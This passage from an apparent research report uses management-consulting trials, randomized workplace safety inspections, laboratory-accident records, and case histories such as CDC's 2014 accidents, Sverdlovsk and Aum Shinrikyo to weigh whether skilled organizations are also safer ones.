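The consultants spent a month examining plants at all 17 firms and setting up ways to measure output and quality. They then spent four months introducing 38 standard practices at 11 randomly chosen firms. The practices included keeping the factory floor tidy, recording defects by type and analyzing them daily, and tying pay to performance. The factories had plenty to improve, as 19% of the average factory's manpower went into checking and mending cloth, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary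 by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials.

Output at the treated plants rose by 9.4%, and productivity, which compares output with the labor, capital and materials used, rose by 16.6% within a year. J-PAL reports that quality defects fell by about half, while the Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogs trials of business policy, reports a fall of about a third. Either reduction easily outweighed the effect of faster production. If the figures refer to defects per unit of cloth, a plant producing 9.4% more would still have 45% fewer defects in total with the larger fall, and 27% fewer with the smaller.

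This is good evidence that speed and accuracy can improve together, at least in badly run organizations. They did so in the mills because a torn thread or an oil stain makes extra work almost at once, so catching defects early helps a mill work faster. In other kinds of work, an error may harm only outsiders, or do no harm until years later. Such an error doesn't slow its maker down in the same way, so a manager trying to raise output has less reason to look for it. The mills were also far behind standard practice in richer countries. A firm that already records its defects every day has less to gain from the same advice, and may have to slow down to become more accurate.

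J-PAL's tentative explanation is that the mills had failed to adopt these profitable practices mostly because managers lacked information. They did not know about some practices and did not believe that others would raise profits. Competition had not driven out the worst firms either. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues report that the owning families trusted only relatives with senior posts, so the number of male family members was the best predictor of a firm's size. The best-managed firm had only one plant because its founder had no brothers or sons. Poor management therefore did not stop a firm from growing large or staying in business. But weaving is an old technology, and the same firms might have made no progress on a task at the limit of what anyone can do.

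*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that when researchers returned to the mills, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. The Innovation Growth Lab puts the long-run gain in looms per employee at 26.7%, after the workforce was cut by a quarter. The most common explanations for dropping practices were that managers had left and that directors lacked time. Good practices had spread widely to other plants in the same firms but hardly at all to other firms, which suggests that working habits spread slowly between firms even when they are profitable and require no secret knowledge. A laggard that copies a leader's results may therefore lack the leader's habits for a long time.

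### Safety inspections by lottery

Inspectors can fine a firm, so unlike consultants, they can change what it is willing to do as well as what it is able to do. A tradeoff between safety and performance might therefore appear under inspection. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not selected.

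Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the decline lasted at least five years. He also said the study used insurance claims instead of the injury logs that firms keep for regulators because inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order firms to fill them. An inspection can therefore increase a workplace's recorded injuries even as it makes the workplace safer. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after regulators heavily fined a few plants for poor recordkeeping. This is an example of reporting bias, the distortion that arises when some organizations detect and disclose more of their accidents than others.

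Levine and colleagues found no sign that firms lost business because of the extra safety. Of the inspected firms, 4.4% had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Estimated sales were 0.2% higher after an inspection, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, which does not rule out a serious loss of output. The interval for payroll is narrower, from a fall of 2% to a rise of 3%.

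The study is also less of an experiment than its title suggests. California chose the inspected workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew them from, so they had to build their own comparison group. A review by the US Department of Labor therefore classed the design as nonexperimental and rated the evidence of cause and effect "moderate".

Levine, Toffel and Johnson later repeated the work with a real lottery. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lists workplaces with high injury rates, and when a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software picked some at random. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, the sample covered 13,251 workplaces. In the analysis they had specified in advance, the researchers estimated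 that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). They found no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version, gives a larger estimate of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The two estimates probably differ partly because inspectors eventually visited many of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. Johnson and colleagues report that within four years of the listing year, 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others had been inspected under the program. The 4% estimate does not account for those later visits to the comparison group, so it understates how effective inspections were.

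Other researchers' results vary more. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Singleton and Li (2017) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them in line for a federal inspection. They estimated that inspections reduced injuries serious enough to disrupt someone's work by about 20%. In *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) ran a randomized trial with 2,520 worksites and found no significant effect. But they could rule out only reductions of more than 40%, so their result is compatible with all the others. Together, the studies indicate that inspections probably reduce injuries modestly and are unlikely to cause a large loss of business.

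It is less clear whether inspections make firms more careful or more capable. If firms improve because they fear fines, the threat of a visit should reduce injuries even without one. Johnson and colleagues tested this using the same kind of cutoff. Workplaces with injury rates just above it were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below. Among workplaces that were never inspected, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below. This may be because managers learn something from the visit itself, or because OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so the uninspected ones did not know about the threat.

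Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would do the most good, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the most expected injuries. The second method ranks workplaces by total expected injuries rather than injuries per worker, so inspectors may visit a large workplace with a moderate injury rate before a small one with a very high rate. A regulator of dangerous technologies would face a similar choice between inspecting the least competent developer and inspecting the one doing the most hazardous work.

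### Errors too rare to count

Defective cloth and workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to compare between groups, but catastrophes are too rare. Suppose that each workplace has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year and that inspection halves it. If inspectors visited half of the 13,251 workplaces in the federal study, the expected number of catastrophes over five years would be about 3.3 among the uninspected workplaces and 1.7 among the inspected ones. Luck could easily produce or erase a difference that small. The trial would have to run for about 70 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

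Common accidents can serve as a proxy for rare ones only if they have the same causes. An inspector who gets a firm to repair its handrails will prevent falls but may not reduce the chance of an explosion. The mills improved by recording their defects each day and tracing the causes, which no developer can do with a disaster that has not happened yet. The volunteers in the race knew the exact odds of a setback and could lose only a few pounds of their own money.

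## What laboratory incident records show

Some biological laboratories could start an epidemic by mistake, and researchers have been collecting reports of laboratory accidents since the 1940s. These reports clearly show that well-equipped laboratories with trained staff have accidents. It is much harder to tell whether such laboratories have fewer accidents than others doing the same work, because the reports rarely include how much work each laboratory did.

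### How an infection enters the record

A laboratory accident usually begins with something small, such as a needle prick, a broken tube or a dangerous culture opened outside its protective cabinet. Regulators call a worker's possible contact with a pathogen an "exposure", but this report calls it a "contact" because it uses "exposure" to mean the amount of hazardous work. A case in which a worker catches the disease is called a laboratory-acquired infection, and a case in which the pathogen gets out of containment is called an escape.

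An accident enters the public record only if someone notices and reports it. The worker may tell a safety officer, who may have to notify a regulator. A doctor may describe an unusual case in a journal, and reporters may hear about a death. Even if a worker falls ill, the illness may not be counted as a laboratory infection. Coelho and García Díez (2015) point out in *Biological Risks and Laboratory-Acquired Infections* that the source is hard to establish when the same microbe is also circulating outside the laboratory.

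Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. BSL-1 is for microbes that rarely harm healthy adults, and BSL-2 is for those that cause moderate disease, such as *Salmonella*. BSL-3 is for those that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and BSL-4 is for viruses such as Ebola. A separate scale of risk groups, also from 1 to 4, ranks the pathogens. The rules on protective equipment, sterilization, waste and building design get stricter at each biosafety level (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025, *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections*). A high level shows that a laboratory has expensive equipment and strict procedures, but not how well its staff use them.

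### Counting the published cases

In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched journals, databases and online reports. They found 94 reports covering 309 infected people, eight of whom died. Half of the infections (154) came from one type of *Salmonella*, mostly in a single American outbreak among students and laboratory employees. The number of infections is a poor guide to the harm, since only one of those 154 people died, compared with three of the seven who caught *Neisseria meningitidis*, a cause of meningitis.

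Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69% of the infections to procedural errors, 7% to needlesticks and 7% to spills. The cause of another 9% was unknown. Their "procedural errors" category includes inadequate training, poor technique and any breach of safety procedures, so it mixes lack of competence with lack of caution.

The same review separately lists 16 escapes, 12 of which reached the outside environment. Most caused no known infections. But *Brucella* bacteria escaped from a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, where staff had used expired disinfectant, and infected 10,528 people, 34 times the review's total for laboratory-acquired infections.

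Escapes and infections also tend to involve different microbes. Risk group 2 microbes caused four-fifths of the infections, while 12 of the 16 escapes involved the more dangerous risk group 3. A safety campaign in teaching laboratories could prevent many infections without preventing any escapes of risk group 3 microbes.

*Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) is a newer review covering 712 cases in 250 reports up to 2024. Research laboratories accounted for 276 infections and eight deaths, and clinical laboratories, which test samples from patients, accounted for 227 infections and five deaths. The other 209 cases fall outside both groups. Needlesticks and ineffective use of protective equipment or containment were major risk factors in both settings. Research laboratories also often reported inadequate decontamination,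 and clinical laboratories often reported improper handling of samples.

These totals don't show which kind of laboratory is safer, because they don't account for how many people worked in each or how many hours they spent on hazardous tasks. The work also differs, because researchers usually know which microbe they are handling, while clinical technologists may have to open a sample to identify the microbe in it.

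Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. In the 50 years of reports that Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues reviewed, the United States had the most incidents, with 162 compared to China's 19. But China had the most people infected, with 10,630 compared to 473 in the United States. All but 102 of China's cases came from one factory in Lanzhou, and without it the United States would rank first on both measures.

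### Why a better laboratory can report more accidents

Most laboratory accidents probably never appear in a journal. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023) concludes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents and that published reports significantly understate the problem. Even the United States has no general laboratory safety law with enforceable penalties outside its program for the most dangerous agents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. Federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research.

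Canadian data give a rough idea of how many laboratory infections go unreported in journals. Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections from 2000 to 2021. Canada began mandatory national reporting in December 2015. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in those six years, roughly ten times as many per year.

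Underreporting is a bigger problem when some laboratories report a smaller share of their incidents than others. In an invented example, Laboratory A carries out 10,000 hazardous procedures a year, and its staff come into contact with a pathogen in one of every 1,000. Laboratory B carries out 2,000, with a contact in one of every 200. Each has 10 contacts a year. Laboratory A trains its staff to notice and report contacts, and it reports 9, while Laboratory B reports 1. Laboratory B looks much safer in the records, although its rate of contact per procedure is five times as high.

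Laboratory B still looks better after adjusting for exposure, with a reported rate of 0.5 contacts per 1,000 procedures against Laboratory A's 0.9. B would have to report at least 2 of its 10 contacts for the reported rates to rank the two laboratories correctly.

There are good reasons to expect such differences in reporting. Manheim and Lewis (2022) note in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* that workers fear blame, laboratories fear losing funding, and governments fear for their reputations. Their paper lists 71 events, mostly accidents, involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. An earlier review of papers in PubMed, an index of medical research, had found only three of these events.

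Many of the others became known because a now-defunct group, the Sunshine Project, had asked American universities for their unpublished records from 2003 to 2006. Most of the known research accidents happened in the United States. Manheim and Lewis think this is partly because so much of the research takes place there and partly because investigators can request American records. They think their list seriously undercounts accidents in the United States, and perhaps undercounts those in other countries far more.

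The list contains few events from before 2003, which Manheim and Lewis attribute mainly to missing records. But they suggest that accidents may also have increased after the anthrax letters of 2001, when the United States rapidly expanded research on pathogens terrorists might use and laboratories may have followed safety standards less closely in the rush. A list of accidents isn't enough to tell how much of any increase came from more research and how much from less caution.

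Some institutions appear several times. Texas A&M University has four entries, three of them from 2006. In one, a researcher caught *Brucella* while cleaning an aerosol chamber that its inventor, a professor there, had considered foolproof. The same type of chamber was involved in accidents at two other universities that year. Repeated entries may reflect poor practice, a large research program, or unusually full disclosure.

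### Canada's mandatory reports

Canadian law removes some of these problems by requiring every licensed facility to report contacts with pathogens in risk group 2 or higher. Facilities also report many events that turn out to be harmless. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) classed 361 of 928 events from 2016 to 2022 as confirmed contacts and 355 as confirmed cases of no contact.

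*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents affecting 132 people. One led to a confirmed infection and two to suspected infections. The rate was 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licenses, compared with an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023, but the difference could be due to chance.

In 2022 the rate was 38 per 1,000 licenses, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023). By 2024 it had risen by more than three-quarters. Tran and colleagues suggest that it rose because laboratories had returned to normal work after the pandemic and had become more familiar with the reporting system, which the government had promoted through webinars, courses and inspections. If they are right, part of the increase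 reflects better reporting rather than a decline in safety.

A license is also a crude measure of exposure, because it may cover a large staff or a small one. From 2016 to 2023, government public health laboratories averaged 165 incidents per 1,000 licenses, universities 107 and private companies 11.5. Differences in competence are unlikely to explain all of the 14-fold gap between public health laboratories and companies. Public health laboratories may have more staff per license, do more hazardous work or report more of their incidents. The company incidents in 2024 affected an average of four people each, about twice the average for all incidents. Tran and colleagues suggest that more people may have been working on the task or nearby, but the same pattern would appear if companies mostly reported their larger accidents.

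Facilities can report more than one root cause for an incident. In 2024 they cited human factors in 62% of incidents, problems with standard procedures in 38%, equipment in 34% and training in 32%. "Human factors" covers both slips and deliberate corner-cutting, so the largest category combines failures of competence with failures of caution. The training figure is a clearer sign of missing skill, since it covers absent or unsuitable training and staff who were not proficient at the task.

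Three-quarters of the people affected were technicians or technologists, with a median of 8.5 years of laboratory experience. In the nine infection incidents from 2016 to 2021, El Jaouhari and colleagues found that most of those affected were highly educated and experienced. But that may be because experienced people make up most of the workforce or do the most dangerous tasks. Facilities do not have to tell the regulator how many people they employ or how experienced they are, so no one can calculate separate risks for beginners and veterans from these records.

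Two studies have tried to work around this gap. *Multivariate analyses of risk factors associated with laboratory exposure incidents* (El Jaouhari, Atchessi and colleagues, 2022) grouped 284 incidents by month. It found no link between a month's number of incidents and the median experience of the people affected (p = 0.60), though a monthly median is a crude measure. Each extra mention of a problem with standard procedures was also associated with 13% more incidents, but that result is close to circular, because a month with more incidents will normally have more mentions of every cause.

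Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, studied 1,058 people who had contact with a pathogen from 2016 to 2024, of whom 36 became infected. Those infected had a median of 4.5 years of experience, compared with 8 years for the others, but the researchers judged the effect negligible, and their regressions did not support a link between experience and infection. Infections occurred in 8 of 113 students and 21 of 788 technicians and technologists, but the overall difference between job roles was not statistically significant.

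How an exposure is discovered also affects these proportions. Of the 12 people who swallowed a pathogen, 7 became infected, compared with 6 of the 663 who may have inhaled one. Facilities can list everyone who was in the room when a colleague opened a dangerous culture, but they may learn that someone swallowed a microbe only when that person falls ill. A study that starts with people who have had an accident also cannot show whether experience helps prevent one.

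### American laboratories with the most dangerous agents

The United States monitors a smaller group of laboratories more closely through its Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, including anthrax, Ebola and ricin. Organizations must register, accept inspections and have the FBI check their staff. According to the program's 2024 annual report, 230 organizations were registered and 8,902 people had approval to handle the agents. About three-quarters of the organizations could work at BSL-3, but only eight could work at BSL-4. Few other records cover so many well-resourced laboratories.

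In 2024 the program received 273 reports of a "release", meaning that a worker had contact with an agent or the agent got past its primary barrier, as in a spill outside a safety cabinet. Registered organizations sent 83 of the reports, and the other 190 came from unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample. After these releases, 69 people at registered organizations and 876 at unregistered ones received medical checks or treatment, and no one fell ill.

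Staff at registered laboratories know which agent they are handling and can contain it from the start, so their skill may not explain all of this gap. A hospital technologist may discover that a culture is *Brucella* only after examining it on an open bench, with colleagues nearby. No one has counted how many unregistered laboratories handle select agents without realizing it, so it is impossible to calculate a rate for them.

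Registered laboratories report 83 releases a year, which is about one for every three organizations, or 9 per 1,000 approved people. A strict error rate would require the number of procedures, which the annual report does not include. If each approved person carried out 20 hazardous procedures a year, there would be one reported release per 2,100 procedures, and at 200 a year there would be one per 21,000.

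Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative legal group, used freedom-of-information law to obtain documents that give a total of 158 releases for 2020, one of which made a worker ill. It also quotes another government report, which gives 193 releases for 2018, 66 of them at registered organizations, and no illnesses. Over the three years, there were 624 reported releases and one resulting illness. Releases at registered organizations rose by a quarter between 2018 and 2024, but the totals do not show whether the laboratories made more mistakes, did more work or reported more fully.

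The absence of illness in 2024 also sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. If each approved person had a 1 in 3,000 chance of a work-related infection every year, about 5% of years would still pass without one.

The Federal Select Agent Program reports that no worker in a regulated laboratory has died from work with select agents since the program began in 2003. Manheim and Lewis list a University of Chicago researcher who died of plague in 2009. The program's count excludes his death because he was working with a weakened strain that it did not regulate.

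### Comparing laboratories by competence

The American figures show that well-resourced laboratories have accidents every year, almost none of which make anyone ill. They cannot show that skill lowered the error rate, because there is no comparable group of less skilled laboratories doing the same work. Very few organizations can work at the highest level of containment, so most of the worst possible errors may occur at excellent laboratories, even if those laboratories make fewer errors per procedure than others would.

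None of these datasets compares institutions by competence, though inspection results come closest. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* sorts violations into low, moderate and serious. These grades measure compliance with rules, which depends on caution as well as skill. The program's annual report also gives only national totals for enforcement. In 2024, one organization began a formal plan to correct its problems, and the program suspended no organizations.

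Comparing laboratories would be hard even with full records. A registered organization has a release about once every three years on average. If another organization did the same amount of work but had releases twice as often, researchers would need about 60 years of records for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Comparing groups would be much quicker. If the program divided its 230 organizations into halves by inspection grade, and the worse half had twice as many releases for the same amount of work, about one year of reports would probably be enough to show the difference. But the better half might report a larger share of its accidents, so inspectors would have to look for unreported ones too.

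## Investigations of laboratory accidents and bioweapons programs

Incident counts rarely include what the staff knew, how much pressure they were under or how anyone discovered the problem. Investigators who spend weeks or years on a single accident can often find this out. Their investigations cover too few accidents to give error rates, but they can show how mistakes happen in organizations that differ greatly in skill. Four well-documented cases involve a leading public health agency, a national virology institute, a secret military program and a religious sect.

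### The US Centers for Disease Control, 2014

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had two serious laboratory accidents in 2014. The first to become public happened in a laboratory that supports about 150 others in a national network for responding to bioterrorism. Its staff were testing a faster way to identify anthrax. They had to kill the bacteria in a BSL-3 laboratory before sending samples to BSL-2 laboratories, where workers have less protection.

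CDC (2014), the agency's own review, describes a chain of errors. The laboratory borrowed its method from another CDC laboratory, which had used it on *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax bacteria form spores, which are harder to kill. At least two published papers called for an extra step with anthrax, but neither the supervisor nor the scientist doing the work knew of them. The scientist was relatively new and had never used the procedure on dangerous bacteria. The supervisor asked for a virulent strain when a harmless one would have been good enough.

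The laboratory that supplied the method recommended monitoring the treated samples for growth for 48 hours. After a phone call about the procedure, the scientist believed 24 hours was enough. Nothing had grown by then, so the samples went out to other laboratories. The scientist then tried to sterilize the test plates before throwing them away, but had trouble opening the sterilizer door and put them back in the incubator. A week later, a colleague found anthrax growing on one of the plates. CDC concedes that no one would have discovered the error if the door had opened.

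Frieden, then CDC's director, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff. It later concluded that only about half of them could have had contact with the bacteria. No one fell ill. The samples that left the laboratory had also been treated for much longer than the sample on the test plate, and later experiments showed that the longer treatment killed nearly all the spores.

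In a separate investigation, inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture found that the response had also gone badly. According to *Testimony of Dr. Jere Dick* (Dick, 2014), workers might have had contact with live anthrax in seven laboratories in three buildings. Four days after the discovery, people without clearance could still enter potentially contaminated rooms, and some of the disinfectants had expired. At least one person who had touched contaminated material without proper protection waited five days for a medical examination.

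In its review, CDC mainly blamed the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. Such a plan might have made up for the scientist's inexperience, since a reviewer who knew about spores could have spotted the problem. The laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent live anthrax to two outside laboratories in the belief that the bacteria were dead. It then introduced new checks, but wrote them for DNA samples, and in 2014 the staff were preparing proteins. Frieden acknowledged that CDC had corrected individual incidents over the years without dealing with the wider pattern.

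The second accident began in January 2014, when an experienced influenza scientist worked with a mild bird flu virus and the much deadlier H5N1 on the same day. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) estimates that the work should have taken at least 90 minutes. Entry records show that the scientist left 51 minutes after taking the viruses out of the freezer, a period that included a compulsory shower. The scientist remembered hurrying to a noon meeting. Some H5N1 got into the milder sample, probably during those 51 minutes.

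In March CDC shipped the contaminated sample to a government poultry laboratory, whose staff became suspicious when chickens died. They told the CDC team on May 23. The team leader told no one higher up for a month, until another CDC team that was still using the contaminated virus asked about its odd results. CDC's senior leaders did not hear of the accident until July 9. Every laboratory involved used the level of containment that H5N1 requires, and no one is known to have had contact with the virus.

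A lack of skill does not explain this second accident well. The influenza division typically provided 50% to 75% of the data for the World Health Organization's twice-yearly meetings on flu vaccines, and one of these meetings was only weeks away. CDC lists the division's heavy workload among the causes. A very good laboratory attracts work that a mediocre one would not, so its skill can increase the amount of dangerous work it does and the pressure on its staff to hurry. Although the branch had more than 500 documents in its quality system, the laboratory had no approved written procedure for this task.

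In *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (2015), an outside panel that reviewed safety at CDC called the agency "an incredibly capable organization" but found that many employees saw safety as separate from its real mission. A significant share worried about the consequences of reporting an accident. The panel also warned CDC not to think of itself as "special". These findings describe a very competent organization that was not cautious enough, although the anthrax accident also involved ignorance.

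### The Beijing virology institute, 2004

Ten years earlier, researchers in Beijing had made almost the same mistake as CDC's anthrax laboratory, with worse results. They worked at the National Institute of Virology, part of China's disease-control agency, and were studying the virus that causes SARS, which had killed nearly 800 people worldwide by mid-2003. According to Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, the staff treated the virus in a BSL-3 laboratory to kill it and then used it in an ordinary laboratory. No one had tested whether the treatment worked or checked each batch.

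Two researchers had a SARS-like illness in early February 2004, but the institute did not recognize it as SARS. On March 25 a graduate student studying a different virus developed a fever. *Officials punished for SARS virus leak* (Zhang, 2004) reports that she went to a hospital on her own and later traveled by train to her home province of Anhui. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected three relatives and two patients. Doctors treated the nurse for pneumonia and tuberculosis before suspecting SARS. They did not diagnose the student until about four weeks after her symptoms began.

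A fourth researcher fell ill in April. Liang and colleagues count 11 cases, including four people who worked at the institute. Early reports listed nine because investigators identified the two February cases only later, through antibody tests. Health officials quarantined 862 people in Beijing and Anhui, and the outbreak ended within weeks.

The official investigation blamed the accident on negligence. Zhang reported in the state-run *China Daily* that the director of the disease-control agency and his deputy had resigned and that the government had removed the head of the virology institute and two other officials. Among other faults, the agency had failed to report its researchers' illnesses promptly. Punishment may make managers more careful, but it also gives them a reason to keep quiet about the next accident. The outside panel advised CDC to penalize people only for failing to report.

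Lack of relevant skill played a clearer part in Beijing than in the CDC influenza laboratory. The Beijing researchers normally studied diarrhea viruses and, according to Liang and colleagues, were unfamiliar with SARS. The epidemic had left samples of the virus at 13 institutions in Beijing alone, so some were in laboratories that lacked the habits needed to work with it. These laboratories resemble the slow developer in the earlier example, which kept its old ways of working after it received a dangerous capability.

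But SARS also escaped from laboratories elsewhere. Fleck's *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* counts Beijing as the third of four outbreaks linked to laboratories after July 2003. In the two earlier accidents, in Singapore and Taiwan, the virus did not spread beyond the infected worker.

At both CDC and the Beijing institute, staff took a dangerous microbe out of containment after using a method that no one had properly tested on it. The outcome was better in Atlanta in good part because anthrax, unlike SARS, does not spread from person to person. A faulty door also helped CDC discover its error a week after the first samples left, when it could still offer antibiotics, whereas the Beijing institute had missed two infections before the student fell ill.

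### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military plant that was mass-producing the bacteria, as The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* recounts. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it secretly maintained and expanded its program for decades.

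Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first doubted the American account, according to the National Security Archive. He spent years asking for permission to investigate on site, and his team reached Sverdlovsk in 1992. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a government list of the dead, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 people who died and 11 who survived.

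The researchers knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, and they mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of the 66 had probably been in a narrow strip that ran 4 kilometers from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away, so the wind had probably carried the bacteria.

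Meselson and colleagues also used the wind direction to help date the leak, and concluded that the bacteria had escaped on Monday, April 2. Five of the patients were army reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended classes at a base next to the facility, starting that day. The wind blew along the strip for most of April 2 and rarely did so again that month, and the first patient fell ill on April 4.

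The dates in their case list suggest that secrecy may have led to more deaths. By the time doctors confirmed anthrax on April 11, at least 21 people had died, but at least 27 of those who died later were not yet ill. If the authorities had announced an airborne release on April 2, doctors would have had more than a week to give those 27 people antibiotics. Health teams did give antibiotics to patients' households, but the public warnings were about meat and sick animals. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes that the military kept the nature of the outbreak from local health authorities, who might otherwise have saved more lives. Officials at the facility later said they had known of no escape.

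Meselson and colleagues could not find out what caused the release, or even what work the facility was doing at the time. The outbreak therefore provides almost no evidence about how often the Soviet staff made mistakes, or whether this mistake came from poor skill or haste. It does show how much harm one mistake can do once an organization has deadly material. The researchers estimated that only a tiny amount escaped, yet it killed people several kilometers away.

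### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy, apocalyptic Japanese sect that ran its own weapons programs in the early 1990s. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its biological program as the most extensive yet discovered outside a government. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on extensive interviews with leading members, some of them on death row, to learn how the sect ran these programs.

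Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that the program has received far less attention than the sect's chemical attacks, probably because so little information was available. According to Bleek, repeated failures did not persuade the sect to give up. A commercial firm or government laboratory might have cut off funding, but a group that answers only to its leader can keep trying as long as its money lasts.

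The sect's chemical program got further. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) lists three deliberate releases of the nerve agent sarin within about a year. In March 1994 the sect tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group, but the spraying equipment on its van malfunctioned and contaminated the operators. In June it attacked the town of Matsumoto, killing seven people. In March 1995 it released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, though the attackers had hoped to kill many more.

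Incompetence protects the public more directly from a group that wants to kill than from an ordinary laboratory, because the group's successes are the main danger. CDC staff who failed to kill the anthrax in their samples put their colleagues at risk, but when Aum's sprayer broke, the fault hurt the attackers and spared their target. This protection was only partial, since the sect tried again three months later and succeeded.

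At the launch of his team's study, Danzig suggested that the sect did better with chemistry because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while biological work requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria", according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). That feel is a form of tacit knowledge, which can't be learned from a recipe.

### What holds bioweapons programs back

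Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar at George Mason University, has made the fullest argument that such skills decide whether a program succeeds. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues from studies of past programs, including the American and Soviet ones, that gathering the necessary information and expertise does not guarantee success, because the outcome also depends on intangible factors. This contradicts the common assumption that a determined government or terrorist group could easily make biological weapons once it had money, materials and published information.

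Her 2014 book of the same name develops this argument from archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. *Barriers to Bioweapons* describes bioweapons development as slow, difficult and expensive, and says it rarely achieves what its backers expect, however much they invest. The book emphasizes organization and management. A team has to turn individual knowledge into a shared working practice, which its members learn largely from one another. Secrecy makes this harder, because scientists in a hidden program cannot freely consult outsiders, or sometimes even colleagues.

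According to a summary of an interview with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley by George Mason University (2024), even a thorough knowledge of civilian uses of biological agents does not easily carry over to weapons. The summary adds that AI does not remove this barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. AI systems have become far more capable since the assessment was made in January 2024, so its claim about AI needs testing again.

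Aum fits much of this account. It had money and scientists, worked in secret and failed to make a usable biological weapon. But its chemical program, which had the same leader, funds and need for secrecy, killed 20 people. The sect's organization therefore cannot by itself explain why one program failed and the other partly succeeded. Danzig's distinction between hands-on skill and recipes can explain the difference, so the case is better evidence that tacit knowledge matters than that organization does. However, different people ran the two programs, and the biologists may have been less able than the chemists.

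Police broke up Aum Shinrikyo's leadership after the subway attack, so no one can know how close its biological program was to working or whether it would have succeeded with more time.

The Sverdlovsk accident makes Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument less reassuring. She does not consider the Soviet program a success (her chapter on it is titled "Failed Integration"), yet a leak from a Soviet military facility in 1979 killed at least 66 people. A useful weapon has to survive storage, work when delivered and do what its makers intended, whereas an accident requires only dangerous material and a leak. A program can therefore cause a disaster long before it achieves its purpose, or without ever achieving it.

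The thesis concerns success in making weapons, so this does not refute it, but the thesis gives only limited support to the idea that weak developers are harmless. The barriers may stop some groups before they have anything dangerous, as seems to have happened with Aum's biologists, and stall others partway through the dangerous stage, which was the worst outcome in the earlier example.

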